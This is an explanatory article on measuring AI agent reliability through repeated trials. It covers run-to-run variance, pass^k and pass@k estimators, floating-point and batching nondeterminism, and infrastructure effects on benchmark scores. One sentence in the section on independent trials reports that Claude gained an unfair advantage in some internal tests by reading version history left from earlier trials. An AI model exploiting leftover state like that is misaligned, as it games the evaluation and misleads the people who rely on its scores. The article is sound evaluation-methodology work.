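# Repeated trials and run-to-run variance in judging the reliability of AI agents

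## What a repeated trial measures

An AI agent is a computer system, built around a language model, that works toward a goal over many steps. It opens files, runs commands or fills in web forms, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Developers and outside testers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for judging whether the agent finished each one. The usual score is the share of tasks the agent completed, with one attempt at each.

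An agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, so a score from one attempt per task mixes ability with luck. It also doesn't show whether the agent will succeed every time, which is what people who rely on it most want to know. Repeating the attempts averages out some of the luck and lets the tester see which tasks the agent does dependably and which it does only occasionally.

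Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a small example of how luck can affect a comparison. One configuration of a coding agent scored 0.054 higher on average than another because it scored 0.300 higher on a single task. When Jarmak ran each configuration three times, the gap shrank to 0.0035. Both configurations scored 0.800 on that task in every repeat, so the original lead came from one unusually low score.

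### Agents, tasks, trials and success probability

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a system that operates autonomously to achieve goals, using tools and running in a loop. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that testing an agent means testing the language model together with its harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. The same model in a new harness therefore counts as a new agent for testing purposes.

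A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task. A run is one pass over the whole benchmark, with one trial of every task, so five runs of a 100-task benchmark make 500 trials. The grader is the logic that scores a trial, in the simplest case as a pass or a fail. It should score what the agent did, not what it reported. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Usage varies a good deal between papers. Many use "run" for a single attempt, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) calls a task an "instance" and a trial a "sample".

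Testers run repeated trials to estimate the success probability *p*, the chance that a given agent succeeds on a given task in a fresh trial. Milletarì and Kundu treat *p* as fixed but unknown. The outcome can vary from trial to trial while *p* stays the same. The value of *p* depends on the agent, the task and the grader together, so it may be different for another agent on the same task. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the observed rate *c*/*n* is an estimate of *p*.

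The estimate is less reliable when the trials are not independent. Anthropic advises testers to start every trial in a clean environment, because leftover files or a memory shortage can make several trials fail for the same reason. Leftover data can also inflate the results. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history from earlier trials.

One pass or one fail is weak evidence about *p*. An agent with *p* = 0.9 is only three times as likely to pass a single trial as an agent with *p* = 0.3. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task graded from 0 to 1. The model Qwen scored 0.80 on its first attempt and 0.10 on its third, while Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A tester who kept only the first attempts would have ranked Qwen far ahead, but the third attempts would have reversed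 that ranking.

### Four tasks, five trials each

A hypothetical benchmark with four tasks (*M* = 4) and five trials per task (*n* = 5) is enough to show what an average leaves out.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Successes (*c*) | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 | 100% |
| B | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | 4 | 80% |
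| C | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | 1 | 20% |
| D | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 | 0% |
| All tasks | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 10 of 20 | 50% |

The agent averages 50%, but it doesn't succeed about half the time on any single task. It is reliable on task A, fails on task D and is erratic on tasks B and C. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would have the same expected average but wouldn't be reliable on any of them. This difference matters when deciding what to delegate, because the agent in the table can take over task A, while a person should keep doing task D. Testers capture part of this difference with pass^k, the chance that all *k* independent trials of a task succeed. The reported score also depends heavily on which run a tester publishes, since run 3 gives 25% and run 4 gives 75%.

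"Reliable" and "hopeless" describe only these five trials, though, and *p* may be less extreme. An agent that fails one time in five still passes five trials in a row about 33% of the time. Milletarì and Kundu point out that passing every trial does not establish a success probability of exactly one, nor does failing every trial establish a probability of zero. According to Anthropic, a 0% pass rate over many trials with a leading model is most often a sign of a broken task.

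On real benchmarks, an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases, each a programming scenario paired with a simulated user. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the model Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once, but only 12 of those every time. A single run could not have distinguished those 12 from the 12 it passed only some of the time.

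Half is probably too high as a general guide, because Podivilov and colleagues deliberately chose a mid-range model that was inconsistent enough to expose the variation. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether language models can operate particle-physics software, found much more consistent behaviour. Across ten models and 28 tasks, 82.5% of the model-task pairs gave the same result in all five repeats. But a tester can't assume consistency without measuring it, even after trying to remove the randomness. *WatchPoint* (2026) set the model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its next word, to zero and still found that 11.5% of web-development tasks changed outcome between two equivalent runs.

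### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

The **standard error** is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. Task B has an observed rate of 80% from five trials, so its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5), or about 18 percentage points. Running four times as many trials would halve it.

A **confidence interval** expresses that uncertainty as a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For task B, the exact binomial method gives a range from 28% to 99%, which is compatible with an agent that usually fails or one that almost never does. For a single trial that passes, the same method gives 2.5% to 100%.

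The **p-value** (no relation to the success probability *p*) is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing had changed. Suppose the agent's success probability on task C is known from long experience to be 20%, and a new version passes four trials out of five. An unchanged agent would pass at least four only 0.7% of the time, so the p-value is 0.007. Researchers customarily call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the new version is no better, which would also depend on how plausible an improvement was before the trials.

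**Power** is the probability that a study detects a real difference of a stated size. Suppose the new version's true success rate on task C is 50%, up from 20%. With five trials, it must pass at least four to reach significance, and the test's power is therefore only 19%. When the result is significant, the observed success rate is at least 80%, well above the true 50%. Jarmak warns that the effects low-powered experiments detect tend to be exaggerated.

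### Three questions with different sources of chance

A reported success rate can be used to answer at least three questions, and data that are enough to answer one may be nearly useless for another.

Repeated trials can measure how well an agent does on a particular set of tasks. The tasks are fixed, so the chance variation comes from the trials. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the quantity being measured benchmark accuracy. Testers can make the uncertainty as small as they like just by running enough trials of the same tasks.

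NIST uses "generalized accuracy" for how well an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. Estimates of it are subject to chance in the selection of tasks as well as in the outcome of each trial. A thousand more trials of tasks A to D would give precise estimates of the success probabilities for those four tasks but very little information about a fifth. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time on hard tasks and 80% of the time on easy ones averages 35% if three-quarters of the tasks are hard, and 65% if three-quarters are easy. Milletarì and Kundu note that more trials cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. Correcting it takes more tasks or better-chosen ones. In NIST's analysis of language models on a set of science questions, the intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models could differ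 significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions.

Repeated trials of one trained agent are not enough to show whether a training method produces better agents, because that agent is only one draw from the method. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its data. A training seed fixes these choices for one training run, and a new seed gives a different agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recounts that Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times, changing only the seed, and got substantially different results. Jarmak cites a study by Reimers and Gurevych in which comparing a single score from each of two identical systems gave a "significant" difference in up to 26% of cases, although the nominal rate was 5%. The statistical test correctly described the two observed runs but did not measure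 how much the method varies from one run to the next.

Supporting a claim that a training method makes agents more dependable, for example at customer service, requires several trials per task, enough tasks, and more than one trained agent per method.

### What a robustness claim asserts

An average success rate is one minus the average failure rate, so "fewer failures" may only mean a higher score. A robustness claim is the narrower claim that the agent fails less often than before when it repeats a task it can do, without failing more often on other tasks.

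Assuming that five trials reveal true success rates, three possible successors to the agent in the table show different kinds of change. The first succeeds 5, 5, 4 and 0 times on tasks A to D. Its average rises to 70% because failures on the two erratic tasks, B and C, fall from five to one, which is a gain in robustness. The second scores 5, 4, 1 and 4. Its average is also 70%, but tasks B and C fail as often as before, and task D now also succeeds only sometimes. The agent can do more, but it is no steadier at what it could already do. The third scores 4, 5, 1 and 0. A developer who looked only at task B would think the problem solved, but the failure has moved to task A and the total is unchanged.

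The root-cause-analysis study *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) gives a real example similar to the successor with the steadier B and C. It compared how well two language models, Luna and the stronger Sol, diagnosed faults in software systems, with three passes over each case. Sol solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more of the cases at least once, but the share solved on some passes and not others was 7–8% for Sol, compared with 32–36% for Luna. Three passes are few, but a difference that large is unlikely to be luck, and nearly all of the improvement is in consistency.

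Moved failures are harder to interpret because they appear even when nobody has changed the agent. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on the parts of web pages, ran GPT-5 mini twice on the same 278 tasks and got 52.5% both times. Yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, with about 24 newly passed and 24 newly failed. Any before-and-after comparison has to account for this variation. When Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 104 banking-support tasks, the average success rate rose by 14.5 points, well outside its margin of error. The observed rate went up on 69 tasks and down on 28, but only 46 of those 97 changes were large enough for their 95% intervals to exclude zero. Nobody can tell from the counts alone how many of the 28 declines the training caused.

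## Where run-to-run variation comes from and how large it is

An unchanged agent can pass some tasks it failed in an earlier run and fail others it passed. The model picks its words partly at random, the server running it rounds numbers differently from one request to the next, and the tools, simulated users and machines around the agent also vary. On a coding benchmark of 500 tasks, these differences together typically move a single-run score up or down by one or two percentage points, and occasionally by three.

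### Token sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A lower temperature raises the chance of drawing the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always takes that token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

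An unusual sampled token can change what an agent does next, whereas in a chatbot it may change only the phrasing of an answer. Each token an agent produces becomes part of the input for all later ones, and a different command returns a different result, so two attempts that first differ by a single word can end up editing different files.

Outcomes still changed between the *WatchPoint* runs with the temperature set to 0. This setting can also make the agent considerably better or worse.

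### Why temperature 0 does not give identical outputs

Horace He points out in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that commercial model services give varying answers even at temperature 0. This is partly because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 therefore rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that result rounds back to 1 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 rounds up to 1.0078.

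The order of the sums changes because of other people's traffic. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up the arithmetic. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (Willison (2025)), He argues that server load, and therefore batch size, varies unpredictably, and that this is the main reason nearly all model services are nondeterministic. The computation usually contains no step where the order in which parallel processors finish matters, so He rejects the popular explanation that their unpredictable order causes the nondeterminism.

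Yuan and colleagues traced how a rounding error leads to a different answer. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and in models that reason at length before answering, the top two tokens are often nearly tied. In one case, the model's next word was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". On another run of the same question, "have" ranked first, with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know", and the two answers diverged from that word on.

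The study tested four open-weight models, whose parameters are public, on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, over 90% of one model's greedy answers differed somewhere across the twelve setups in BF16, compared with only 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format. The standard deviation of that model's score across setups was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. The abstract gives a much larger figure of 9 points, but it comes from a competition test with 30 problems, where each answer is worth 3.3 points.

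There is less reason to worry about precision when the temperature is above 0. Yuan and colleagues argue that testers using BF16 at those temperatures may need substantially more runs. On MATH500, average scores varied more in BF16 than in FP32 for all four models, but the standard deviation was never much above 0.6 points. On the 30-problem test, where each average covered 64 runs, one model's average scores varied more in FP32. A tester who already samples and averages over runs has little to gain from changing the number format.

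People who run their own models can reduce this variation. Using FP32 is one way, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues instead store the model in 16 bits and calculate in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergent answers below 3.4%. Batch-invariant software, which performs the sums in the same order whatever the batch size, removes what He identified as the main cause. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists processor models, driver versions and library updates as other things that can alter the arithmetic, and cautions that removing such differences has drawbacks. Someone who tests a hosted model can't control any of this. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recorded the model names they requested but not which build of the model answered, because the service chose the build.

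### Tools, environments and simulated users

An agent's environment adds variation that a language model answering questions doesn't face. A command may take longer in one run than in another, a web page may load after the agent has looked for it, and a download may fail. Other changes build up over months. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found defects in 28 of them. One kind of defect they describe is drift, where outside software that a task depends on changes after the benchmark's release. Repairing the tasks raised scores across 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking, so a score from an old copy of a benchmark is a poor baseline for a new run.

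Some benchmarks use a second language model to play the user. Its replies can vary from trial to trial just as the agent's do, so the agent may get a vague answer in one trial and a precise one in the next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the content of a reply can affect agents that operate a desktop computer. After a failed attempt, the agent received either a bare notice of failure or a simulated user's explanation of what was wrong, and it could retry up to five times. GPT-5 completed 63% of tasks in all three trials with explanations and 56% without them. For Kimi, the figures were 63% and 50%. The study changed the feedback on purpose and did not measure how much a simulated user's wording varies by chance, so the size of that contribution to run-to-run variation is unknown.

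Vague instructions have a similar effect, because the agent may read them differently each time. One task was to make Times New Roman the default font. GPT-5 changed it for the open document, which is a reasonable reading, but the grader expected a change for all future documents. With instructions rewritten to spell out what the grader checks, GPT-5 completed 58% of tasks three times out of three, up from 45%. Its average success rate rose by almost as much, so the rewriting both made the agent more consistent and helped it with tasks it had been failing outright.

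### Machine resources and time limits

The machines that run the tasks can also change the score. Anthropic ran the experiments in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) after its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Each task ran in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processor time. Anthropic's system shut a container down as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allocation, while the leaderboard's system allowed short bursts above it.

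The engineers then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six different resource limits. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times the recommended resources, the success rate did not change detectably, because most of the trials that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing a full set of data-science packages for a problem that a short program could solve. In total, the success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strict limit (p < 0.01). On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs whose tasks need less memory, Anthropic gave the agent five times the baseline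 memory, and its score rose by only 1.54 points.

If a tester keeps the limits fixed, every run has the same advantage or handicap, so repeated trials cannot reveal it as they reveal trial noise. It can distort comparisons between scores from differently equipped machines. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups match. Its engineers have also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they have not measured this formally.

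Time limits can make scores vary with an agent's speed. An agent that sometimes finishes just after the deadline will pass some trials and fail others with the same solution. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to recalibrate time, memory and processor allowances for version 4.0, and gave every task an eight-hour limit. Leading models now rarely or never run out of time, though Sonnet 5, whose running times varied widely, still did occasionally.

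### How far scores move on a coding benchmark

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the combined effect of such causes on agents that fix software. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, with automated tests to check each fix. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general-purpose model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each model ran in two harnesses (which the paper calls scaffolds), the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. They tested each of the six model-harness pairs at its recommended temperature and at 0. Ten runs of each of these twelve configurations produced 60,000 trajectories, the complete records of what the agent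 wrote and what its tools returned.

The table gives the mean success rate over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
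| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0 had the widest range, from 60.6% to 66.6%. Ranges grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation measures the noise better. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of an unchanged agent would differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time, and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. A 2-point gain based on one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a gain of that size takes about nine runs per agent.

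These standard deviations are this small because each score averages over 500 tasks. On a 100-task benchmark with the same mix of easy, hard and erratic tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would grow to about 3.4.

Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the total score does. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, the paper estimates that at least one of five trials would succeed on 52.9% of tasks (pass@5) and all five would succeed on only 15.5% (pass^5). Results would therefore be mixed on 37.4% of tasks. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the estimates are 76.2% and 49.1%, leaving 27.1% mixed.

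Bjarnason and colleagues describe their maximum gap of 24.9 points in two inconsistent ways. In the introduction, it is the gap between the best and worst cases (pass@k minus pass^k), which can't be right for five trials because the two gaps given above are both larger. In the results section, it is the largest gain from pass@1, the average success rate in a single trial, to pass@5, and is attributed to Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. This second description fits the other numbers, and would take that agent from a pass@1 of 35.4% to a pass@5 of 60.3%.

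Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs and was unchanged in two. Ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so the increases may well be chance, but we would expect a sharp fall if token sampling were the main cause of the variation. DeepSWE-preview's score dropped by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, while Devstral-2's stayed about the same. Using temperature 0 to reduce noise may therefore mean measuring a weaker agent than the one people will use.

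The study also compared trajectories token by token to find where two attempts at the same task first differ. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). For Qwen3-32B, the median rose from token 9 to token 32. Greedy decoding delays the first difference by a few dozen tokens, but the median attempt still diverges within the first 1% of the trajectory.

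Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at the same task, both at temperature 0, were identical for 93 tokens but ended differently. The task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework, so that a program could loop over its pages. After the shared tokens, one attempt continued by planning to search for the class, and the other by planning to check the Django source code. The first then searched a single file that it assumed was the right one, while the second searched the whole directory and looked at more of the code. Both found the right file, but the first put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program, and the second put it in the right place.

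It illustrates the mechanism well, but early divergence often doesn't matter. Devstral-2's attempts also diverge early, and it would still solve 49% of the tasks five times out of five. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the variation, which is plausible, but they did not test this by comparing tasks of different lengths.

All three models are open-weight, and the size of the spread may not carry over to newer systems. Variation comes from tasks that an agent solves only sometimes, and an agent that solves nearly every task has few of these. Production agents also often summarise or shorten long conversations, which neither scaffold did. Still, the result is not unique to one laboratory's setup. Shen and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points in their own experiments on the same benchmark.

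A team automating a single task can't average out run-to-run variation over 500 tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The median pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' mean scores. Retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from the agents' work rather than the scoring.

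### Removing the randomness from desktop agents

If sampling and rounding were the main causes of inconsistency, removing both should make an agent succeed either every time or never on a given task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 tasks in ordinary desktop software, with three trials per task. They compared normal sampling with a condition that combined temperature 0 and batch-invariant inference. In a third condition, the agent also wrote a plan once and followed it in every trial. Each cell gives the average success rate, then the share of tasks that succeeded in all three trials.

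| Model | Normal sampling | Deterministic | Deterministic, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 32.9% / 22.2% | 29.3% / 16.6% | 31.3% / 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% / 12.5% | 25.9% / 18.0% | 26.2% / 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% / 15.2% | 29.0% / 20.5% | 26.4% / 16.9% |

Deterministic decoding made Qwen less reliable and the other two models more reliable. Each change was a net 19 or 20 tasks and was statistically significant in a paired test. The average success rate moved in the same direction as reliability each time, so as with DeepSWE-preview, temperature 0 changed how well the agent did the tasks. The fixed plan returned Qwen to roughly its starting level but erased most of UI-TARS-1.5's improvement.

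If both the agent and the computer were deterministic, each task would pass all three times or not at all, and the two figures in a cell would be equal. Instead, the gap between them narrowed only from 10.1 points to 7.9 for OpenCUA and to 8.5 for UI-TARS-1.5, and it widened from 10.7 to 12.7 for Qwen. If the inference really was deterministic, the remaining variation must have come from the environment, perhaps because small timing differences changed the screenshots the agent received.

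Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also deliberately altered the desktops used by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi. They changed the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icon set and time zone, all of which they regard as cosmetic. Each model had one trial on the standard desktop and two on altered ones. The share of tasks that Claude completed in all three trials fell significantly, from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which was not significant, and Kimi's hardly changed. The researchers conclude that such changes degrade reliability, but only Claude's results clearly support that. They also suggest that removing randomness leaves an agent less able to adapt to small changes, but their experiments can't confirm this because they never ran the deterministic agents on the altered desktops.

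### Running repeated trials in practice

Testers should hold fixed everything that isn't part of the comparison, including the model version, prompt, task set, harness, grader, time limit and machine resources. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found that changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by up to 8 points, or four tasks. Anthropic recommends giving each task's container a guaranteed amount of machine resources and a higher limit at which the system shuts it down. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors without a significant change in the score.

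Hosted models will change, and testers can only make sure the changes affect both sides of a comparison equally. They can alternate the trials of two agents instead of testing one this week and the other next week. Anthropic suggests running trials at several times of day and on several days to average out the effect of traffic.

Other kinds of variation should stay in the test because users will encounter them. People will run the agent at its normal temperature, on a busy server, with their own desktop settings and their own way of phrasing a request. Removing all of this variation makes the result more repeatable, but only for conditions that no user has. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs for those who have the resources, and FP32 for those who must rely on a single greedy run. Deterministic settings are most useful for reproducing a particular failure during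 debugging. If real conditions vary more than the benchmark does, the tester can deliberately add variations to the benchmark, using the same set for every agent.

Testers can start every trial from a clean state by using the method in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, where Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave each run its own container, carried nothing over from earlier runs, and blocked all network access except to the model. A new container does not reset anything outside it, so if a task uses an online account or a shared database, the tester has to restore that too. Updates to the benchmark between trials can also make the results hard to compare. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench now number their versions to show what each update requires. Testers must run the trials again after a change to the tasks, tools or resources, but they can regrade the old trials after a change to the grader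 and keep the old results after a change to the documentation.

Testers need a rule for counting crashed trials, preferably one written down before they see any results. Suppose 500 trials produce 300 passes, 171 failures and 29 crashes, the same 5.8% crash rate that Anthropic saw under its strict limit. The success rate is 60.0% if crashes count as failures and 63.7% if they are left out, a larger difference than many of the improvements that papers report. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that the crashed trials would have succeeded as often as the others. Anthropic's experiment suggests otherwise, since most of its crashed trials would have failed anyway.

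A reasonable rule is to score a crashed trial according to what caused the crash. When the agent causes it by using too much memory, running out of time or exceeding its output limit, the trial should count as a failure, since a user would have got nothing from it and a rerun would give the agent an extra attempt. When something outside the agent causes it, such as a broken machine or an outage at the model service, the tester should record the crash and rerun the trial from a clean start. If the cause is unclear, the tester can report two scores, which in the example are 60.0% if all 29 crashes count as failures and 65.8% if they all count as passes.

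Readers also need the number of trials that produced no score. In the first study of *Identical Runs, Different Results*, for example, 113 of 116 runs delivered a program, but only 103 received a score.

Infrastructure crashes lower a measure of consistency more than they lower an average, because a single crash makes a whole series of trials count as failed. If crashes hit 5.8% of trials at random and count as failures, an agent that makes no mistakes of its own will pass five trials in a row only 74% of the time. With a crash rate of 0.5%, it will do so 98% of the time.

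## Computing the chance that every trial succeeds

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* independent trials of a task succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does, both averaged over tasks. For a single task with success probability *p*, the first is pᵏ and the second is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Both equal *p* when *k* is 1, so pass^1 and pass@1 both equal the average success rate. The two measures diverge quickly as *k* grows. An agent with *p* = 0.8 has a 17% chance of succeeding in all eight of eight trials, but is almost certain to succeed in at least one.

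### From finding a solution to repeating it

Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k in a 2021 paper on the code-writing model Codex. It suits programming because a developer who needs one working program can generate several, run the same automated tests on each and keep one that passes. The failures waste only computing time.

In customer service, an agent can't cancel a booking three ways and keep the best result, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for this kind of work. In the benchmark, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to resolve the request using database tools while following the company's written policy. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. A trial passes only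 if the final database shows the return and no other change, and the agent has told her both amounts.

The best of the twelve models tested, GPT-4o, averaged 61.2% on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Every trial of a task used the same database and customer instructions, and only the wording sampled by the agent and the simulated customer could differ. The agent was therefore failing to handle several versions of essentially the same conversation. These models are long out of date, but many later benchmarks have adopted the measure.

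### Counting the sets of trials with no failure

Testers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate pass^k from *n* trials with *c* successes. One way is to list every possible set of *k* trials and count the sets that contain no failure. There are C(n,k) sets in all, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A set without a failure must come entirely from the *c* successes, and there are C(c,k) of those. The estimate for one task is therefore

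C(c,k) / C(n,k),

and pass^k for the benchmark is the average of this over all tasks. If *c* is smaller than *k*, no set is free of failures and the estimate is zero.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. Any particular set of *k* independent trials has a pᵏ chance of containing only successes. The estimate is an average over such sets, so its expected value is also pᵏ. Overlap between the sets affects how much the average varies but not its expected value.

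The same reasoning gives the estimator for pass@k. A set of *k* trials contains no success only if all of them come from the *n* − *c* failures, so the estimate is 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k).

Many people would instead put the observed rate into the formula to get (c/n)ᵏ, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. The table gives the results of all three formulas for the four-task benchmark from the first section, with five trials per task and *k* = 2.

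| Task | Successes (*c*) | pass^2, unbiased | pass^2, plug-in | pass@2, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| C | 1 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Task B shows why the two estimates differ. If we draw two of its five trials at random, the first has a 4/5 chance of being a success. If it is, three of the remaining four trials are successes, so the chance that both succeed is 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.60. The plug-in estimate is 4/5 × 4/5 = 0.64, which would be the chance if we put the first trial back before drawing the second. On task C, where the agent succeeded only once, the plug-in estimate is still above zero because it counts that success twice.

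The plug-in estimate of pass^k is too high on average for every task whose true success probability *p* is strictly between 0 and 1. For *k* = 2 the excess is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so for a task with *p* = 0.5 and five trials, the expected estimate is 0.30, while the true value is 0.25. Running more trials per task reduces this bias, but adding more tasks doesn't, because no task has a downward bias to offset it.

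### The cost of having few spare trials

When *n* is only slightly larger than *k*, a single trial can change the unbiased estimate sharply. With ten trials and *k* = 8, there are 45 possible sets of eight. Eight successes give one set without a failure, so the estimate is 2.2%. Nine successes give nine such sets, or 20%, and ten give all 45, or 100%, so one lucky trial can raise the task's score from 20% to 100%. Fewer than eight successes give zero.

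If exactly one of a task's n trials fails, the unbiased estimate of the chance that k trials all succeed is 1 − k/n. A tester can use this formula before running any trials to see how much a single failure would lower the estimate.

Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, use the ten-trial example to introduce pass^k. They write that an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials sounds ready for production but has only a 2.2% chance of giving eight users in a row a good experience. This is a poor forecast. If the agent's true success probability is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. A 2.2% chance would require a success probability of about 62%, well below the 80% the testers observed.

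The formula is correct, since an unbiased estimate only has to be right on average. An agent with *p* = 0.8 will get an estimate of 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, depending on how many of the ten trials succeed. These estimates average 17%, but none of them is a sensible prediction for a single task. The plug-in estimate is more sensible here, but ten trials are too few for a precise forecast. After eight successes in ten trials, the 95% interval for *p* is 44% to 97%, so the chance of eight straight successes could be anywhere from 0.2% to 82%.

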